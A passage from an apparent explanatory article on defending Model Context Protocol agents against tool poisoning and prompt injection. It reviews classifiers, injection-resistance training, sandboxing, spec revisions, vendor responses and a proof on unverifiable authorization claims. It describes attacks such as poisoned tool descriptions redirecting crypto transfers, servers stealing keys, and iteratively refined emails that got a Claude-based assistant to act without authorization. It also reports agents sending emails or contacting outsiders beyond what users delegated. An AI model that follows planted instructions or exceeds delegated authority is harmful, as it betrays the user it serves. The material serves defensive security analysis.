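Scanners for other kinds of text have a deeper problem, which is that they may not recognize a false claim of authorization. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting prompt injection, on 4,200 pairs of business emails they had written. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed an authorization the user had not given or made a neutral request. The chance that the classifier gave a randomly chosen hostile email a higher risk score than a randomly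 chosen neutral one was 0.43 for one version and 0.59 for the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This was a hard test for Prompt Guard because Meta did not design it for such claims. It was also given only the email, while whether the claim was false depended on what the user had authorized. But scanners of tool results usually lack the facts needed to check those results.

MindGuard, a research system, examines the model instead of the text. It analyses which parts of the context a model attends to when planning a tool call, and can trace a bad call to the description that caused it. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a precision of 94–99%, meaning that nearly all its alarms were genuine. MindGuard needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model over the internet do not have.

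### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them. This training may explain much of the gap between models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but those tests did not isolate its effect.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian made a cleaner comparison between Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of the same model trained further to resist prompt injection. Each model acted as an email assistant able to send messages. In one condition the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In the other the user asked it to reply. In a separate test with 4,300 human-written injections, the assistant had to summarize the emails and report suspicious content.

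| | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Sent an email when the user wanted only a summary | 49.8–54.0% | 85.1–88.2% |
| Sent an email when the user wanted a reply | 97.3–97.7% | 99.7–99.8% |
| Reported the injections written by people | 89.8% | 54.6% |

Neither model followed any of the 4,300 injections. But SecAlign was more likely than the other model to do more than the user wanted when an email contained an ordinary-looking request, and much less likely to report an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught the model to react to a particular style of attack. The result shows that a lower success rate on familiar attacks can come with worse judgement elsewhere. It doesn't show that training generally backfires, because it covers only one model, with training that others have since improved on.

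Clearer instructions from the user also help. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was authorized to do with a request to contact an outsider, which the agent was not authorized to do. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 0% and 12%, respectively.

Experience with legitimate requests had a similar effect. With no history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. After it had handled some legitimate requests from the same sender, it carried out 7.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

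A company that relies on its model to resist injection has no guarantee that the resistance will last. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider contractually promises a level of protection, and an update could strengthen or weaken it. Even a model that ignores every planted instruction may still use false data, such as a wrong exchange rate.

### Isolating servers from one another

The protocol's isolation of servers usually ends at the model, which reads all their descriptions in one context.

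Separating the servers' code does not change this. *AgentBound* includes a test in which each server ran in its own container, a restricted environment with its own files and network access. A time server's poisoned description led the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers it made through a different server. The containers did not stop the attack because the second server was allowed to make transfers of that kind.

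A host could go further and give each server, or each group of trusted servers, a separate conversation. The poisoned description would then never share a context with the payment tool. But the user could no longer combine the tools in one task, which is often the reason for connecting them. Separate agents that exchange messages would make this possible again, but the attack could spread through those messages.

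A reader of Willison's newsletter proposed a more flexible rule, which Model Context Protocol describes in its post on tool annotations. Labels would show whether each tool reads private data, reads untrusted content or can send data out. Once a conversation had taken in untrusted content, the host would block any action that could send data out, or ask the user first.

This could work well for an agent that rarely reads outside text, but a research agent that opens a web page in its first minute would be restricted for the rest of the conversation. The rule also needs accurate labels, so someone other than the server's author would have to supply or check them.

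### Sandboxes and least privilege

A sandbox's limits apply whatever the program or the model attempts. The system in *AgentBound*, which researchers in Switzerland built for MCP servers, resembles the permissions on an Android phone:

1. The server's developer lists the kinds of access it needs in a short file, the manifest. The weather server might need the internet but not the user's files.
2. When the server starts, the user approves specific access, such as one web address or one folder.
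3. The system launches the server in a container that contains only what the user approved.
4. Any attempt to reach something else fails.

The researchers wrote a server that tried to steal a private login key. It succeeded without the sandbox. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the full restrictions it could not read the key either. They also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that the sandbox stopped nine attacks, all of which tried to reach files, commands or addresses outside the approved limits. One was a rug pull, which failed even though the host had accepted the changed description.

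Attacks that stayed within the limits succeeded, including the redirected transfers and one that inserted a hostile command into a database the server had to use. The sandbox also cannot stop a server from returning false information.

The protection added a few tenths of a second to server startup and less than a thousandth of a second to individual operations.

Writing accurate manifests is a bigger practical obstacle, so the researchers used a language model to generate them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of these to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct, but most developers never answered, and the figure is based on 17 favourable replies out of 21 settled ones. In a more convincing check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated ones agreed on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%). Most of the errors left out a permission the server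 needed, which would break a feature rather than expose the user.

These tests show that the sandbox enforces its limits, but they don't show that people would set good limits. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests for the malicious servers, and one researcher approved the permissions. A real attacker would write the manifest and could request broad access, which the user would then have to refuse.

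A server that requested broad permissions would not look unusual. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the popular servers need outgoing network access and 74.1% need to read files, so at least 57.2% need both. A server with both permissions can steal a file unless the user also restricts which files it can read and which addresses it can contact.

A sandbox on the user's machine cannot confine a remote server, so least privilege applies instead to the credentials the server holds. The Agentic AI Foundation advises giving a server's token access only to what its tools need, separating reading from writing, and enforcing the limits outside the agent. It cites GitHub's setup for automated workflows, in which the MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions does the writing, and a gateway controls which tools the agent can see. A planted instruction could still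 mislead such an agent, but the agent could not write through that server.

### Human confirmation

None of the large tests measured how many attacks users stop by reviewing tool calls before they run. The demonstrations with incomplete dialogs and the small user study by Song and colleagues suggest that this check is unreliable.

The number of approval requests is part of the problem. The MCP servers on Corelight's workstation made more than 1,600 connections in a week. If even a tenth of them had required approval, the administrator would have seen about 32 dialogs each working day. Confirmation is more likely to work when it is limited to a few actions with serious consequences, such as payments to a new account, and when the dialog shows the details that matter.

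Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server can interrupt a call to ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm the price of a new project or a command that would delete data, according to the protocol's release post. This protects users from a model's mistakes, but much less from a malicious server, because the server controls both the question and its wording.

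### Where defences are missing

*MCP-DPT* compares 49 kinds of attack with 13 security products and research systems. It assigns each attack to the layer that could stop it earliest and records which of the 13 could plausibly detect, block or limit it. These are the researchers' judgements about design, not test results.

| Layer | Highest coverage by one system | Systems with no coverage (of 13) |
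|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | 5 |
| Host | 38% | 3 |
| Client software | 36% | 5 |
| Server | 50% | 3 |
| Network connection | 50% | 10 |
| Registries and supply chain | 100% | 4 |

The paper concludes that hosts, network connections and supply chains have the weakest protection. Its figures support this for hosts and network connections but not for supply chains, where one system covers every listed attack and another covers 83%. Registries may not use these systems, however, so attacks that the systems could stop may still succeed.

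Weak coverage of hosts matters most for attacks that start in a tool. The paper's main example is a rug pull, in which a server looks harmless when its author submits it, passes any check the registry makes, and behaves maliciously only later, when the agent is running. By then, the host is the layer that can detect the attack. The paper also lists no system that addresses false messages between agents or attacks that divert an agent's sequence of tool calls.

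### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings privately to four organizations before publication. All four declined to treat the behaviour as a flaw in their software.

| Organization | Software | Subject of the report |
|---|---|---|
| The MCP project | Official developer kit | Rug pulls |
| LangChain | LangChain framework | Authenticity of the data it passes on |
| LangChain | LangChain framework | Checking of tool arguments |
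| Microsoft | AutoGen framework | Changes to a tool's schema |
| deepset | Haystack framework | Tool poisoning |

There are three positions among the replies. A useful test for each is a weather server that is harmless when the user approves it but later changes its description so that the agent misdirects the user's email.

The protocol's maintainers wrote that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The case for this view has four steps:

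1. A server announces changes to its own tools.
2. A malicious server can stay silent or lie.
3. Protection therefore cannot depend on the announcement.
4. The host handles every call before it goes out, so the host should review it.

The first three steps are right, and the fourth is right about who sees the calls. In the test case, a host that displayed the full email call would give the user a chance to notice the wrong address. But the user can review the call only after the hostile description has reached the model, and has to recognize that the address is wrong. Reviewing calls would not have exposed postmark-mcp, whose code added the extra recipient after receiving a correct call.

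The argument also leaves out a check that needs no announcement, in which software compares the description it has just received with the one the user approved. The developer kit could do this if the host stored the approved description's fingerprint between sessions.

LangChain replied to the first report that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The strongest argument for this position is that a library serves thousands of applications, and its maintainers cannot know what each one needs. Legitimate tool descriptions contain instructions and mention other tools, so a library that removed suspicious text would break some harmless software, as the scanner's false alarms suggest. Developers also need to be sure that the library passes on exactly what the server sent.

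Once the weather server starts sending a malicious description, a library that passes descriptions on unchanged will deliver it just as it delivered the harmless one. LangChain could keep to its principle of passing descriptions on unchanged and still help by reporting when a description differs from the last one, which requires no judgement about what the text means.

The principle is weaker for LangChain's second reply. LangChain was responding to a report that the library did not check arguments against the tool's schema, and it answered that this was intended. A schema is a formal rule, so checking arguments against it requires no knowledge of the application. But such a check, like Pydantic AI's type checks, would let most hostile sentences through.

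Microsoft and deepset both treat a configured server as trusted. Microsoft wrote that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. deepset called the behaviour "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability" and expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service. This is a good argument when the server is local and unconfined, because its code can already read the user's files and its author gains little by also deceiving the model.

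It fails the test for two reasons. First, the user trusted the server as it was when they approved it, and it changed afterwards. Second, if the server is remote, controlling it does not give the attacker access to the user's email, so the attacker needs the changed description to get that access. deepset's comparison with other outside services has a similar weakness. A conventional program handles a weather service's reply by fixed rules, so the reply cannot make the program use its email function differently. Microsoft's own finance-department example describes a rug pull of this kind.

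Microsoft's reply was about AutoGen, but Shaikh and Montaruli tested AG2, a separate project that grew out of it. deepset did promise to explain the assumption more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that there is a "structural accountability vacuum", in which each layer passes responsibility to the next. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the replies. The maintainers named the host, not the frameworks, as the place for review, and the quoted LangChain replies do not assign the job to model developers. It would be fairer to say that all four organizations leave the problem to whoever builds or configures the finished application.

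Leaving the final decision to the host is defensible, because only the host has the approved description, the new one, the user's request and the proposed call. But a small company that builds an agent with LangChain thereby becomes the maker of a host, perhaps without realizing it, and neither the kit nor the framework detects changes for it. The easiest solution would be for kits and frameworks to detect changes by default and let each application decide how to respond.

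### What the protocol's revisions require

The November 2025 revision of the MCP specification dealt mainly with consent and identity. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the revision calls for the user's explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server. This addresses code that runs before the first tool call, which approval of individual calls cannot catch. The user still has to judge whether the server is honest. The revision also lets an application request more permissions as it needs them, and lets a company rather than each employee decide which applications may connect to one another.

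The July 2026 revision went further on logins. Its release candidate, announced in May by Model Context Protocol (2026), and the final list of changes contain several rules that affect security:

| Change in July 2026 | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clients must check the identity of a login service when its reply includes one | Stops some confusions between a real login service and an attacker's | The reply should include the identity but does not have to |
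| Clients must not reuse credentials with a different login service | Keeps one service's credentials from another | Each client has to implement the rule correctly |
| Requests carry the tool's name in a header | A company's gateway can block a tool without reading the whole message | The header does not reveal harmful arguments |
| Servers may question the user only while handling a request | Prevents dialogs that appear from nowhere | The server still writes the question |
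| Common labels for tracing requests | Helps investigators follow one call across several services | The labels do not explain why the model made the call |

A rule in the specification also takes time to reach working software. The maintainers did not fix the credential flaw in the official Python kit until September, more than a month after the revision. To narrow this gap, they now require the project's test suite to cover a proposed change to the standard before it can become final, and they use that suite to grade the official kits.

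The Model Context Protocol's July list of changes contains no rule on checking, signing or pinning tool descriptions. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) explains that the specification as a whole has a small core of absolute requirements and many optional or conditional clauses, so that very different applications can use it. In such documents, "must" is binding, while "should" is a recommendation that a developer may set aside. The people who build and run hosts remain responsible for noticing changed descriptions, confining local servers and deciding which servers may share a conversation.

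Shaikh and Montaruli propose that the protocol label text as either description or instruction, and that clients be able to prevent descriptions from changing between sessions. The labels would have the same weakness as tool annotations, because a malicious server could label its own text falsely. Preventing changes to descriptions would help directly against rug pulls.

Public guidance now covers the problem. In 2026 the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*, which Shaikh and Montaruli describe as a deployment warning. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, lists tool poisoning as MCP03:2025 in its top ten risks for MCP. Shaikh and Montaruli trace two of their attack types to that entry, including instructions hidden in the descriptions of a tool's arguments. Customers can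 cite such guidance when choosing a supplier, but it does not oblige framework developers to change their software.

### Whether an agent could recognize every attack

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. They start from a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends and receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and the authority under which it is shared. An email may state that a department head has approved a refund. The agent should act only if the statement is true, but the text is the same either way.

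Their proof makes this precise. The agent observes two kinds of information: z, which it has been able to verify, and u, which it has not. Suppose there are two possible situations in which both z and u are identical. In one, the action is right. In the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is wrong. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it acts with the same probability p in both. Then

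chance of carrying out the attack = p

chance of blocking the legitimate request = 1 − p

An agent accepts legitimate requests and the attacks that match them at the same rate, so one that accepts 95% of the legitimate requests also carries out 95% of the matching attacks. A more intelligent model would not do better, because the information needed to tell them apart is missing.

The proof depends on three assumptions. The first is that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove this, and they say it depends on the means of verification in each application. The second is that the attacker can imitate the legitimate case without contradicting anything the agent has verified. The third is that the agent must decide using only the information it already has. If it can ask the user, check a signature or look up a record, u becomes smaller and the agent may be able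 to tell the two situations apart. They acknowledge all of this, and add that each means of checking covers only some of the false claims an attacker could make. They use "may" in their title's claim that agents may always fall for such attacks, and they state that defences are not futile.

Their experiments show that this is a practical problem for at least one kind of agent. They had one language model write emails to an assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no authorization from its user to send anything. The attacking model had access to the assistant's standing instructions, received feedback after each failure and could try up to 15 times in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that had not gone through this process. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

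Few real attackers would receive such detailed feedback, and the tests involved emails, not MCP servers, so the rates are weak evidence of how dangerous a compromised tool is. The argument still applies to tools, because a tool's result can also contain claims that the agent cannot check.

The proof concerns an agent's decision to act. Limits on its actions reduce the harm a wrong decision can do, and they do not depend on recognizing the attack. The sandbox in *AgentBound*, for example, blocked access to the private key without any assessment of whether the server was honest.

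Capping payments can make an agent's decisions easier without making it better at detecting lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payment agent receives a message saying a supplier has changed its bank account, and that one such message in 1,000 is false. Paying the wrong account would lose $50,000, and refusing a genuine change would cost $20 in delay. Always accepting loses an average of $50 per message (0.001 × $50,000), while always refusing loses about $20 (0.999 × $20), so refusing is better. If the company caps payments to a new account at $5,000 until somebody telephones the supplier, accepting loses an average of only $5 per message, and the agent can safely accept most of the time.

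The reply does not refute the proof. A cap is a fixed policy that delays some legitimate payments, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would predict, and the telephone call is one of the checks they recommend. A cap also does not protect payments within it. An attacker could still collect $5,000 from each false message the agent accepts, just as the poisoned time server could redirect transfers that the sandbox allowed.
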